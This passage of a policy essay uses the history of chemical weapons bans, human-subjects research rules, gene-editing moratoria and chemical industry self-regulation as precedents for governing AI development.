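Between 1900 and 1990, one state is confirmed to have used chemical weapons against another in four conflicts: the First World War, Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in 1935–36, Japan's war in China, and the Iran-Iraq War of 1980–88. States also used them in colonial and civil wars. The Trench, a site that Zanders runs, mentions British use against Bolshevik forces in Russia in 1919 and Spanish use against Berber rebels in Morocco from 1921 to 1927.

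The argument from military value fits these cases well. Iran and Iraq fought along a static front with massed infantry attacks, much as armies had in the First World War, and most of the other victims had few masks. But the cases also fit Price's argument that the taboo began as a rule among "civilised" nations, which made gas easier to use on anyone the attacker placed outside that group. Italy claimed that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilised nation. Iraq's foreign minister defended his country's use of gas in 1988 by telling critics, "You are living on a civilized continent." Both theories predict gas attacks on poorly equipped people outside Europe, so these wars don't favour either one.

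Cases where chemical weapons were not used are more helpful. Germany had nerve agents in the Second World War but did not use them in battle. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, points out that many of its newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began. Gas then became a low priority because Germany was short of raw materials and had won early victories with ordinary weapons. The German armed forces also feared retaliation. The general commanding their chemical troops later said that starting gas warfare on D-Day might have had incalculable consequences for Germany, given the Allies' control of the air.

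Price and Tannenwald accept that fear of retaliation mattered, but ask why it deterred governments from using gas and not from firebombing. They also argue that armies were unprepared for gas partly because legal and moral opposition had stopped it from becoming a standard weapon. This is a good point because it means the norm may itself have lowered the weapon's military value. Their argument doesn't account for Germany's shortage of raw materials, though.

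Their strongest case against the rival view is the war in the Pacific. American forces were fighting Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where gas would have been very effective. Their claim that the United States faced no threat of retaliation in kind is overstated, since Japan had already used gas in China. But Japan could not have gassed American cities on any significant scale, and President Roosevelt still promised in 1943 that the United States would not use gas first.

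A 1944 survey of American enlisted soldiers in Hawaii suggests how far the norm had spread in the ranks. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* reports that 24 percent of these soldiers wanted to use chemical weapons first against Japan and another 67 percent favoured them only in retaliation. Soldiers who had experienced tear gas in training were less supportive. Few of the men held an absolute taboo, but most accepted a rule against first use, which was close to the Geneva Protocol as governments had ratified it.

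The way governments talk about gas has changed more clearly. Germany openly defended using it in 1915, and in the 1920s a US senator argued that blinding an enemy for an hour was kinder than using bayonets and shrapnel. Neither Italy in the 1930s nor Iraq in the 1980s made that argument. Iraq denied using gas until the last year of the war, then claimed a right to defend its territory while saying that it supported the general ban. Finnemore and Sikkink would count this as an excuse that reveals a norm. Low military value cannot explain Iraq's denial, because a government has no need to deny using a weapon that is merely ineffective. The taboo seems to better explain why armies hide their use of gas, though military value seems to better explain where they have used it.

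### How the 1993 treaty became possible

Iraq's attacks showed the weakness of banning only the use of chemical weapons. Iraq could lawfully stockpile them, partly with equipment and ingredients from Western companies, and it suffered few consequences when it used them. In March 1988 its aircraft gassed the Kurdish town of Halabja and killed thousands of people. Governments met in Paris the following January, reaffirmed the Geneva Protocol and urged other states to join it. They also worried that more countries were acquiring chemical weapons.

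Diplomats in Geneva had been discussing a complete ban since the late 1960s, and inspection was the main obstacle. In 1984 George Bush, then the American vice-president, presented a draft that would have allowed inspections anywhere at short notice. The Soviet Union rejected the idea, but in 1987, under Mikhail Gorbachev, it accepted mandatory inspections in principle. The two governments agreed in 1989 to exchange data on their stockpiles, and in 1990 to stop production and destroy most of what they had. In May 1991 Bush, now president, announced that once a treaty was in force the United States would not use chemical weapons even in retaliation. He also dropped a demand to keep a small stock until every country capable of making chemical weapons had joined the treaty.

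These were critical states because their two stockpiles made up more than nine-tenths of the chemical weapons that governments later declared. A treaty without them would have left nearly all the weapons in place. Their agreement also helps explain why the negotiations could succeed in the Conference on Disarmament despite its consensus rule, since the two most important members had already settled their main differences.

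The treaty also affected thousands of companies that had never made a weapon. Many could have made one, or its ingredients, in their existing plants, so inspectors would need access. Companies worried about losing trade secrets. But the sales to Iraq had embarrassed the industry, and diplomats who knew little about chemical plants might write unworkable rules without its help. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, already had its own safety code and advised negotiators on inspections. Industry representatives from many countries publicly backed a ban at a conference in Canberra in September 1989, and companies opened plants for trial inspections. The finished treaty has an annex on protecting confidential information.

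The treaty also gave companies a commercial reason to want their governments to join, because member countries must restrict trade in certain chemicals with non-members. When some US senators fought ratification in 1997, the association lobbied for the treaty and warned of lost exports. The industry was in an unusual position because the treaty banned something that almost none of its companies sold, though inspections were a nuisance. The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April, five days before it entered into force.

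Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may never develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons "under any circumstances", and must destroy any they have. Those words rule out retaliation, and most states have withdrawn the reservations to the 1925 Geneva Protocol that had allowed it. Some Arab governments objected to the convention because Israel kept its undeclared nuclear weapons. In 1996, Price and Tannenwald took this as a sign that the taboo against chemical weapons was strong, because the objectors were complaining about other countries' weapons and did not defend the use of gas.

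### Inspecting a civilian industry

The convention defines a chemical weapon by its purpose, because the same chemical can have both peaceful and military uses. Chlorine, for example, purifies drinking water but also killed soldiers at Ypres. A toxic chemical, or an ingredient for making one, counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. This definition has the advantage of covering substances nobody has invented yet. According to The Trench, technical committees of the League of Nations worked it out after 1925, and it first appeared in full in a draft disarmament treaty of the early 1930s.

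Inspectors still need to know where to look, so the convention lists chemicals in three schedules according to their danger and their civilian uses. The schedules determine what members must report and how closely inspectors watch it, but they don't set the limits of the ban. Each government collects figures from its companies and sends yearly declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Inspectors then visit a selection of plants with a few days' notice or less. They compare the records with the equipment and materials on site, and check that nobody is making undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals.

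The numbers of visits in 2025 come from the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026):

| Type of plant | Examples of chemicals | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: few or no civilian uses | Sarin, VX, ricin | 11 |
| Schedule 2: some civilian uses, in modest amounts | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas | 49 |
| Schedule 3: made in bulk for industry | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 10 |
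| Other chemical production facilities | Unlisted organic chemicals | 130 |

Nearly two-thirds of the inspections were at plants in the last group. Some of these plants make no listed chemical but have flexible equipment that could be switched to making weapons. The inspections covered 39 countries. There were only 200 of them, and several thousand plants worldwide are open to inspection, so most are not inspected in a given year.

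Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. For other sites, the convention provides challenge inspections, which any member can request anywhere in another member's territory. The accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within twelve hours, so an accused state cannot block it alone, as it could if the council had to approve inspections by consensus. The state can still protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons by covering equipment or limiting access to some rooms.

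No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years. If inspectors found nothing, the government that made the accusation would be embarrassed and might face a request in return. The procedure may have deterred some cheating, but no one can measure that.

### The declared stockpiles and Syria

In July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last remaining stockpile declared by any member. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2023) called this "a great success". Members had destroyed about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents under international supervision. Both the United States and Russia missed the original deadline of 2007 and its extension to 2012. Japan is still destroying the weapons it abandoned in China during the Second World War, and by January 2026 it had destroyed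 149,378 of 174,417 declared items.

"Declared" is an important qualification, as Syria showed. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the convention under a negotiated US-Russian plan. In *Taboo or Not Taboo*, Price (2013) argued that the attack was reinforcing the taboo, because both sides in the war denied responsibility, the outcry was widespread, and the Syrian government had agreed to disarm.

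The OPCW verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile by the following year, but President Bashar al-Assad's forces kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The Trench's *Remarks at the CWCC webinar on ‘Reinforcing the Norm Against Chemical Weapons’* point out that Syria was a member of the convention at the time. Members did not suspend its voting rights until April 2021. Price was right that governments would condemn the attacks and that Syria would deny them, but neither the condemnation nor treaty membership stopped Assad.

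OPCW staff had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014, and they learned much more after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By March 2026 they had resolved only 7 of 26 open questions about the old programme, and more than a hundred sites might have been involved. The new government has given them access and tens of thousands of documents. But when inspectors arrived at a base near Aleppo in January to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard, and promised to investigate.

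OPCW members restored Syria's voting rights in July, according to Euronews' *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reported that in August OPCW teams verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs. Shatta's *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026), an article from Syria's state news agency, reported that a first chemical missile was destroyed in November. Inspectors could supervise the destruction of the weapons Assad declared, but they had a real chance of finding the rest only after the government changed.

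### Allegations and findings in 2025 and 2026

The OPCW's power to say who used a chemical weapon also varies by country. In June 2018 its members voted to let it identify the perpetrators of attacks in Syria, but it has no such standing mandate anywhere else. Its fifth report under the Syrian mandate, in January 2026, found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter dropped a gas cylinder on Kafr Zeita in October 2016, injuring 35 people.

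The OPCW has confirmed several times that samples from the battlefield in Ukraine contained CS, a tear gas. Police may use CS against rioters, but the convention forbids it as a method of warfare. FDD (2025), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, described the findings as confirmation of Russian use. But the OPCW has not named a user, and Russia and Ukraine each accuse the other.

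In February 2026 Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said their own investigations had found that Alexei Navalny, the Russian opposition leader who died in prison in 2024, was poisoned with epibatidine. This toxin comes from a South American frog, but laboratories can also make it. The OPCW's director-general replied that killing anyone with a toxic chemical is prohibited, whatever the chemical's origin. This follows from the convention, which defines chemical weapons by their purpose. His reply settled the legal point but was not an independent finding about Navalny's death.

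There are also allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war. The director-general said in March that no member had sent a sufficiently substantiated request for further action, and that his staff could not act on their own initiative.

Money is also becoming a problem. The OPCW planned 210 industry inspections for 2026 but warned that rising costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent it from completing them. Koblentz reported that by October the United States had halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. Syria has told other members that it has neither the money nor the expertise to finish this work alone.

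## Rules for research on people and genes

Doctors and scientists wrote many of the rules for experiments on people and for genetic engineering, whereas governments negotiated the weapons bans. They were limiting their own work, as AI companies do in their safety pledges. In the United States, both sets of rules gained force mainly as conditions on government research money. Congress wrote the rules on human subjects into a statute in 1974, after a scandal. A few years later it considered a law on genetic engineering but did not pass one.

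### The Nuremberg Code

In December 1946 an American military court in Nuremberg began trying twenty-three Germans, twenty of them physicians, for murder and torture in experiments on concentration camp prisoners. *Fifty Years Later* (Shuster, 1997) reports sixteen convictions and seven death sentences. The judges also set out ten principles for experiments on people, now known as the Nuremberg Code. The first is that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential". Researchers must experiment on animals first, keep the risk in proportion to the importance of the problem, and stop if they have reason to expect injury or death. Subjects also gained a new right to end the experiment.

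Much of the wording came from Andrew Ivy, a physiologist whom the American Medical Association (AMA) sent to advise the prosecutors. Ivy testified that his rules described what doctors already did throughout the civilised world. Defence lawyers replied that Americans had run dangerous malaria experiments on prisoners. They also got Ivy to admit that the United States had no printed rules before December 1946. That month, two days after the trial opened, the AMA adopted three short rules on his advice. Few American doctors can have noticed them. The AMA's journal printed them in small type among other items of business, according to ACHRE's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial*, a chapter from a 1990s government inquiry into radiation experiments.

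The judges repeated Ivy's claim that researchers already accepted these principles. As with the 1925 ban on gas, the claim made a new rule look older and more widely accepted than it was.

### Why American doctors ignored the Code

*Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* (Moreno, 1997) gives four reasons why American doctors thought the Code did not concern them. The Nazi doctors' crimes seemed too extreme to be relevant to conscientious scientists, and a concentration camp was nothing like a hospital. Doctors also trusted their Hippocratic tradition and thought the profession could police itself. Finally, an absolute consent requirement would have ruled out research on children, which doctors had done for years and considered important. Jay Katz, a Yale psychiatrist who taught law, described the prevailing view as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary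 code for ordinary physicians". In *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996), Katz argued that the judges had intended the Code to cover ordinary medical research as well.

Officials in charge of nuclear and military research took the Code more seriously. In 1950, when a panel discussed radiation experiments on prisoners, the medical chief of the Atomic Energy Commission objected that the United States had only recently tried Germans for the same thing. Two years later a Pentagon lawyer concluded that the Code already had international legal standing, and a medical council recommended that the Defense Department adopt it. The Secretary of Defense did so in 1953, but in a top-secret memorandum. The Atomic Energy Commission had set its own consent rules in two letters of 1947, but in 1951 staff at its Los Alamos laboratory knew of them only vaguely. Researchers can't follow a rule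 they have never seen, and nobody else can hold them to it. In government-sponsored experiments between 1944 and 1974, researchers injected hospital patients with plutonium and fed radioactive cereal to adolescents in an institution.

In 1964 the World Medical Association, an international body of doctors, adopted its own rules in the Declaration of Helsinki. Judges wrote the Nuremberg Code for use in court, while physicians wrote the declaration for other physicians (Medical Xpress, 2024). In research that might also treat the patient, the declaration relied more on review by other scientists and less on consent. Many doctors found it easier to accept than the Code, but the association could not punish anyone who ignored it. No country has adopted the whole Nuremberg Code as law either, although a 1966 United Nations human rights covenant includes the Code's basic requirement of consent.

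### Beecher's list

Henry Beecher, a professor of anaesthesia at Harvard, tried to show his colleagues that unethical research was not confined to Nazis. In 1965 he described eighteen unethical American studies to a meeting of journalists and said that such breaches were "almost, one fears, universal". Several colleagues complained that he had exaggerated and should not have raised the matter in public. The AMA's journal rejected a longer version, but the *New England Journal of Medicine* published it in June 1966. It gave twenty-two examples of researchers risking their subjects' health or lives without proper consent, according to Harvard Magazine's *Brief life of Henry Knowles Beecher, anesthetist and late-blooming ethicist* (2017).

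Beecher left out the researchers' names to protect them from prosecution. Maurice Pappworth, a British physician, named researchers in a book the next year. Harkness, Lederer and Wikler, in *Laying ethical foundations for clinical research*, judge that Beecher's gentler approach had more immediate influence, partly because other doctors saw him as one of the elite. Beecher mostly fits the description of a norm entrepreneur, but he did not want binding rules. He doubted that fully informed consent was possible, had little faith in review committees, and thought a patient's best protection was a conscientious researcher.

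Jurkovich's test for a norm is whether breaking it brings shame, and by that test consent was hardly a norm among American researchers before 1966. Leading journals had published the studies on Beecher's list, and colleagues accused Beecher, rather than the researchers who ran them, of unprofessional conduct.

### Review as a condition of funding

The first effective rule came from an agency that paid for research. On 8 February 1966 the US Surgeon General, who headed the Public Health Service, told institutions that the Service would fund research on people only if a committee of the researcher's colleagues had reviewed the project first. The committee had to consider the subjects' rights and welfare, the method of obtaining consent, and the balance of risks and benefits. The order came four months before Beecher's article, so the article cannot have caused it, though his 1965 talk may have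 helped. The Public Health Service traced the policy to several years of study by its staff and advisers. The clinical centre at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had also provided a model by requiring committee review since 1953.

The condition required no new statute and no criminal penalties. Universities and hospitals needed the grants, so they had to set up committees whether or not their doctors agreed. More than 700 institutions had done so by the early 1970s. In one survey, about 85 percent of the committees reviewed all clinical research at their institutions, including studies without federal money, probably in large part because a hospital would have found it awkward to defend two standards of care for research patients.

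However, committees varied in quality, and the government rarely checked their work. These weaknesses became a public issue only after the press exposed a study that the Public Health Service itself was running.

### Tuskegee and the 1974 law

In 1932 Public Health Service doctors began observing untreated syphilis in hundreds of poor Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The men believed they were getting free medical care. The doctors withheld treatment, even after penicillin became available. As *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* points out, the researchers published their findings openly in the medical press. In 1967 the Public Health Service extended prior review to research by its own staff, but the policy did not require committees to keep checking projects already under way. A panel of doctors considered the Tuskegee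 study in 1969 and let it continue.

Peter Buxtun, a Public Health Service employee, had been complaining about the study to his superiors since 1966 without success. He then took the story to the press, and Jean Heller's report appeared in the *Washington Star* on 25 July 1972. The government ended the study and appointed a panel to investigate it. The panel also examined the department's research rules, and Katz led that part of the work.

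*Report on Charge III*, by Katz, Brown and colleagues, calls the existing codes "unelaborated tablets of exhortation". The codes were short, had no commentary, and described ideals that busy researchers could easily neglect. They also differed. The Helsinki declaration let subjects withdraw at any time, while the AMA's guidelines of 1966 did not mention withdrawal. The AMA allowed research on children only when adults would be unsuitable subjects, a limit the declaration lacked. Researchers had no authority to turn to when the codes conflicted.

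The panel thought the review committees were a real advance but found serious faults in them. The department's standards were so vague that each committee had to work out how to weigh a risk to a patient against a gain in knowledge. Committees did not publish their decisions, so they could not learn from one another. Researchers often obtained consent "in form alone and not in substance". The department also had no effective procedure for dealing with institutions that broke the rules.

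Katz and colleagues wanted Congress to create a permanent board, independent of the department, to regulate all federally supported research on people and ideally private research as well. They argued that an agency that conducts and funds research cannot judge it dispassionately. They also proposed insurance to compensate injured subjects without proof of fault. Senators Hubert Humphrey and Jacob Javits had already introduced bills in 1972. Humphrey's would have set up an independent board that could stop a study, and Javits's would have turned most of the department's existing policy into law.

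Congress chose something closer to Javits's plan. Under the National Research Act of July 1974, *Public Law 93-348*, the department had to require a review board at every institution that applied for its grants for research on people. The act also created a commission that would last about two years to work out ethical principles. The commission could not regulate anybody, but the department had to publish its recommendations and then either act on them within 180 days or give reasons for refusing. Under a related provision, *42 USC 289a1*, the department may not fund a study that needs review unless a majority of the board's members have recommended it.

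The exposure of Tuskegee explains the timing of the law better than its content. Newspapers had reported earlier scandals, including one in which doctors injected elderly patients in Brooklyn with cancer cells. But the government itself had run the Tuskegee study for forty years, its victims were poor Black men, and the civil rights movement had made such treatment much harder to defend. Congress could act within two years because it had a working system to copy. If the scandal had broken in 1950, Congress would have found only a code that few doctors followed and review boards at a handful of institutions.

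### Belmont, the Common Rule and the gaps in it

The commission published the Belmont Report in April 1979, naming it after the conference centre where its members had met. The report, which HHS reproduces in *Read the Belmont Report*, sets out three principles, all of which the doctors at Tuskegee had violated. Respect for persons means letting people make their own decisions and protecting those who cannot, so researchers must obtain informed consent. Beneficence means avoiding harm and increasing benefits, which requires researchers to assess the risks. Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it, and it applies to how researchers choose their subjects.

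The Belmont Report is about as general as the codes that Katz and colleagues criticised, and it made no specific recommendations for administrative action. Unlike those codes, it had review boards to apply its principles, and a law required institutions to have those boards. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Food and Drug Administration both issued regulations based on the report in 1981. In 1991, according to the University of Missouri–Kansas City, more than a dozen other agencies adopted the core of the HHS regulations, which people now call the Common Rule.

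The government can enforce these regulations by withholding money. In July 2001, after a healthy volunteer died in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University, federal officials briefly suspended almost all of the university's federally funded research on people. Few universities could ignore that threat, but it is weak against anyone who does not need federal money.

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The FDA has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever pays for them, and companies comply because they need the agency's approval to sell their products. No general federal rule requires consent or review for private research outside both sets of rules. In 2012 Facebook changed the news feeds of about 689,000 users to see whether it could affect their moods. The journal that published the results later observed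 that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the Common Rule.

Katz and colleagues had warned about this gap in the 1970s, and the 1974 law required the commission to study it. The *Human Research Subject Protections Act of 2000*, a bill that would have applied the Common Rule to all research on people, did not pass. When agencies revised the rule in 2017, they considered extending it to clinical trials without federal funding but decided against it (Federal Register, *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, 2017). A few states, such as Maryland, have filled the gap with their own laws.

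### The pause on gene splicing

Biologists used the same kind of funding condition for genetic engineering, but they imposed limits before anyone was hurt. In the early 1970s they learned to join pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and cause cancer. In July 1974 a committee under Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists worldwide to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses.

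Scientists kept to the moratorium. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, quotes Berg's recollection that it was "universally observed in academic and industrial research centres". In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, California, to decide whether to end it. Most were scientists, including five from the Soviet Union, but lawyers, journalists and officials also attended. They agreed that most of the work could resume with precautions to match the estimated risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory, and the most dangerous experiments would have to wait.

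The NIH turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines set four levels of laboratory containment and required institutions to have committees to oversee the work. Researchers who broke them risked losing their grants.

The moratorium was much less demanding than the Nuremberg Code. It covered a few experiments that only a small number of laboratories could perform, and everyone expected it to be short. Vermeer attributes its success to the researchers' shared norms and to narrow, technical questions on which they could agree. Most of the researchers also relied on government grants, so they had reason to expect the guidelines would bind their competitors too.

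### Why Congress dropped its bills

The guidelines did not bind companies that used their own money. In 1977 members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills, several of which would have extended controls to all recombinant DNA research. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have set up a national commission to regulate it. Many biologists who had supported the moratorium lobbied against the bills because they feared a statute would be hard to change as knowledge improved.

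They also had new evidence. At a workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977, infectious disease specialists concluded that the weakened laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become an epidemic germ. Other work suggested that bacteria exchange genes with other organisms in nature. Kennedy withdrew his support for his own bill that autumn, and none of the bills passed. The NIH began to relax the guidelines in 1978.

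In 1972 the public learned that government doctors had harmed men in the Tuskegee study, which looked worse the more investigators examined it. Recombinant DNA research, by contrast, had no known victims, and estimates of its danger fell while Congress was deliberating. Researchers also organised against the bills to regulate it, and could point to guidelines that seemed to be working.

Many companies followed the guidelines anyway, and from 1980 the NIH had a formal procedure for reviewing projects that companies submitted voluntarily. The companies probably had several motives. Open defiance could have revived the bills in Congress. A company that had an accident after ignoring the accepted precautions would have struggled to defend itself in court. Some towns had also made the guidelines compulsory, beginning with Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 1977. Many of the companies' scientists came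 from universities where they had already worked under these rules. The cost of compliance also fell as the NIH relaxed the guidelines. However, nobody inspected company laboratories to check how fully they complied, so their record is less certain than it may look.

The funding condition was enforceable against academics. In 1980 Martin Cline, of the University of California, Los Angeles, tried to treat two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA, without approval from his university's review board. The NIH found that he had broken its rules, and he lost federal grants.

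### The argument about Asilomar

Scientists often cite Asilomar as a model of responsible self-restraint. The researchers noticed a possible danger before the public did, stopped work that could have made their careers, and resumed it under rules they could loosen as evidence accumulated. Nobody is known to have fallen ill from a recombinant organism that escaped a laboratory. Vermeer agrees that people widely regard the episode as a success.

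Critics object to who made the decision. Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed and lifted the moratorium, and that they were making public policy in private. The organisers chose most of the participants and kept the agenda to laboratory safety. They left out biological weapons and the ethics of altering human beings, although some biologists had raised both. The historian Susan Wright has argued that the biologists, by defining the problem as technical, made themselves the only people qualified to solve it. Benjamin Hurlbut, who studies science and democracy, thinks scientists have since learned from the story of Asilomar to expect to decide which risks the public should discuss.

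The safety record does not answer this criticism, because Kennedy and Wright were asking who should have authority, not whether the bacteria were dangerous. Both sides are also describing the meeting's narrow agenda, which made agreement possible but kept out questions that non-scientists might have thought more important.

Events in Cambridge suggest that wider participation would have done little harm to the research. In 1976 the city council halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and set up a review board of residents, none of whom worked in the field. After several months of hearings, the board recommended letting the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with a few extra safeguards. In February 1977 the council wrote the biologists' rules and the extra safeguards into law, making them binding on companies as well as universities.

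### The gene-edited babies

Asilomar's organisers had postponed the question of altering human beings. It came up again with CRISPR, a precise and fairly cheap gene-editing tool that researchers had adapted for human cells by 2013. Editing an embryo changes the DNA of the resulting child and that child's descendants. In 2015 scientists publicly called for a moratorium on such editing until they could agree on how to do it safely and ethically.

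In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Other researchers had known of his plans and did not stop him. His work broke Chinese ministry rules, but they carried no criminal penalty for editing embryos. A court instead convicted him of practising medicine illegally and sentenced him in December 2019 to three years in prison. China then changed its criminal law, and since March 2021 anyone who implants an edited or cloned human embryo in a person or an animal can go to prison, for up to seven years in the most serious cases.

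As with Tuskegee, a public scandal turned an existing rule into law within about two and a half years. But China made the conduct a crime for everyone, regardless of who funds the research.

International agreement has been harder to reach. In 2019 prominent scientists proposed that countries voluntarily refuse to approve any clinical use of embryo editing for a fixed period. Other leading scientists replied that a moratorium was unnecessary and would not help. The US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society in 2020, and the World Health Organization in 2021, proposed conditions and oversight for any future use rather than a strict moratorium. In May 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium. Later that year American start-ups announced they had raised money to study embryo editing.

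No worldwide moratorium is in force. Vermeer describes national policies as badly fractured, but they differ less than that suggests on whether to allow pregnancies from edited embryos. Françoise Baylis and colleagues found in 2020 that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited such pregnancies, a few of them with exceptions, and that none expressly allowed them. The United States has again relied on control of spending. Since 2015, Congress's annual budget laws have barred the FDA from considering applications for trials involving such pregnancies. Congress must keep renewing this provision, so the prohibition could lapse without a vote to repeal it.

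### The comparison with AI

Vermeer compares genetic engineering with AI and finds three similarities. Private organisations lead the work but look to national and international bodies for guidance. The people who develop the technology are often the ones who warn about it. People also invest heavily in both fields and expect large benefits from them.

Vermeer also finds differences between genetic engineering and AI, most of which make AI harder to govern. Genetic engineering nearly always involves physical things, such as cell cultures or patients, which laws already covered, whereas AI research produces software. Genetic researchers broadly agreed that the risks were meaningful even when they disagreed about what to do, and Vermeer saw no such agreement about AI in 2024. He also classes AI as having both civilian and military uses, unlike recombinant DNA and embryo editing. The critics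 of Asilomar would not accept this last contrast, which depends on treating biological weapons as a separate subject.

He concludes from this that a moratorium on AI research is unlikely to succeed without agreement on the risks. His example is the March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Developers ignored it, including many who had signed. He allows that a serious incident might change the outcome.

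The first of Vermeer's similarities fits embryo editing better than it fits Asilomar. In 1974 most recombinant DNA research took place in universities that relied on federal grants, and few companies entered the field until after the NIH had written its guidelines. The government could therefore turn the scientists' agreement into enforceable rules without passing a law. An AI company that pays for its own research has no federal grant to lose. The FDA's power over drug companies is a closer precedent because they need its permission to sell a drug, regardless of who paid for the trials.

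## The chemical industry's voluntary safety programme

The American chemical industry allows a better test of a voluntary pledge than the NIH guidelines on gene splicing, because nobody checked how well companies followed those guidelines. The chemical industry's trade association adopted a code called Responsible Care in 1989. A law already required companies to report their toxic emissions, so researchers could compare members with non-members. King and Lenox made this comparison in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) and found that members improved no faster than other companies. The case also bears on whether AI companies' pledges prepare the way for a law or delay it.

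### Bhopal and the duty to report

On 2 December 1984 a cloud of poisonous gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The gas killed thousands of people that night and thousands more later. In March 1985 the Chemical Manufacturers Association started a voluntary programme in which companies talked to people living near their plants and helped local officials plan for accidents. Congress began to consider compulsory programmes the same year, according to *Industry's voluntary program*, a paper from the public relations firm Hill and Knowlton.

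One proposal went well beyond accidents and required businesses to tell the public about routine emissions, including those that harm health only over many years. The House of Representatives adopted it in December 1985 by 212 votes to 211. The Los Angeles Times' *The House* reported that an opponent, John Dingell of Michigan, predicted it would apply even to the neighbourhood hairdresser. The chemical industry and the Reagan administration lobbied heavily against the legislation, according to Westword's *Informed Decisions*, but President Reagan signed it on 17 October 1986.

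The Congressional Research Service's *The Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act (EPCRA)* summarises the resulting law. Local committees had to draw up emergency plans with the plants that handled the most dangerous substances. Manufacturers with ten or more employees also had to report each year how much of each listed chemical they released, if they used more than 10,000 pounds of it or made or processed more than 25,000 pounds. Companies that broke these rules faced penalties, and citizens could sue them. But the act did not limit how much a plant could release. Graham and Miller write in *Disclosure of Toxic Releases in the United States* (2001) that most environmental groups took little interest in the reporting requirement because publishing information seemed weak compared with pollution limits.

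More than 19,000 plants filed their first reports in July 1988, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published national figures the following June, according to the EPA's *History of the Toxics Release Inventory (TRI) Program*. By 1999 reported releases had fallen 46 percent. Graham and Miller warn against crediting disclosure with the whole decline. The Clean Air Act of 1990 also required new controls on toxic air emissions. Three pulp and paper plants accounted for 40 percent of the reduction in discharges to surface water, and one of them had closed.

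### What members promised

The association's members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, four months after the EPA published its first national figures. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30 to 14 percent. Polls also showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could suffer when a careless one had an accident. By 2000, the chemical industries of 45 countries had adopted versions of the programme, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

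Every company in the American association had to accept ten principles and six codes, which together contained more than a hundred management practices. The codes covered pollution, plant safety, workers' health, transport, products after sale, and relations with the community. They listed what companies had to organise but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could satisfy this by using less paper in its offices.

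Each member company also assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". This was partly because antitrust law restricts how far competitors can jointly punish one another.

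### How King and Lenox tested the programme

The data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members of the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but members tended to be large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox added up each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals, weighting each chemical by how dangerous it was. They based the weights on the EPA's thresholds for reporting accidental spills, which are one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of the same size and industry would normally release that year. A plant's score was the difference between its actual and expected releases, and a firm's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

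Members started with worse scores than non-members and operated in dirtier parts of the industry. They were also larger, better known and more dependent on chemicals, as one would expect of firms with the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation.

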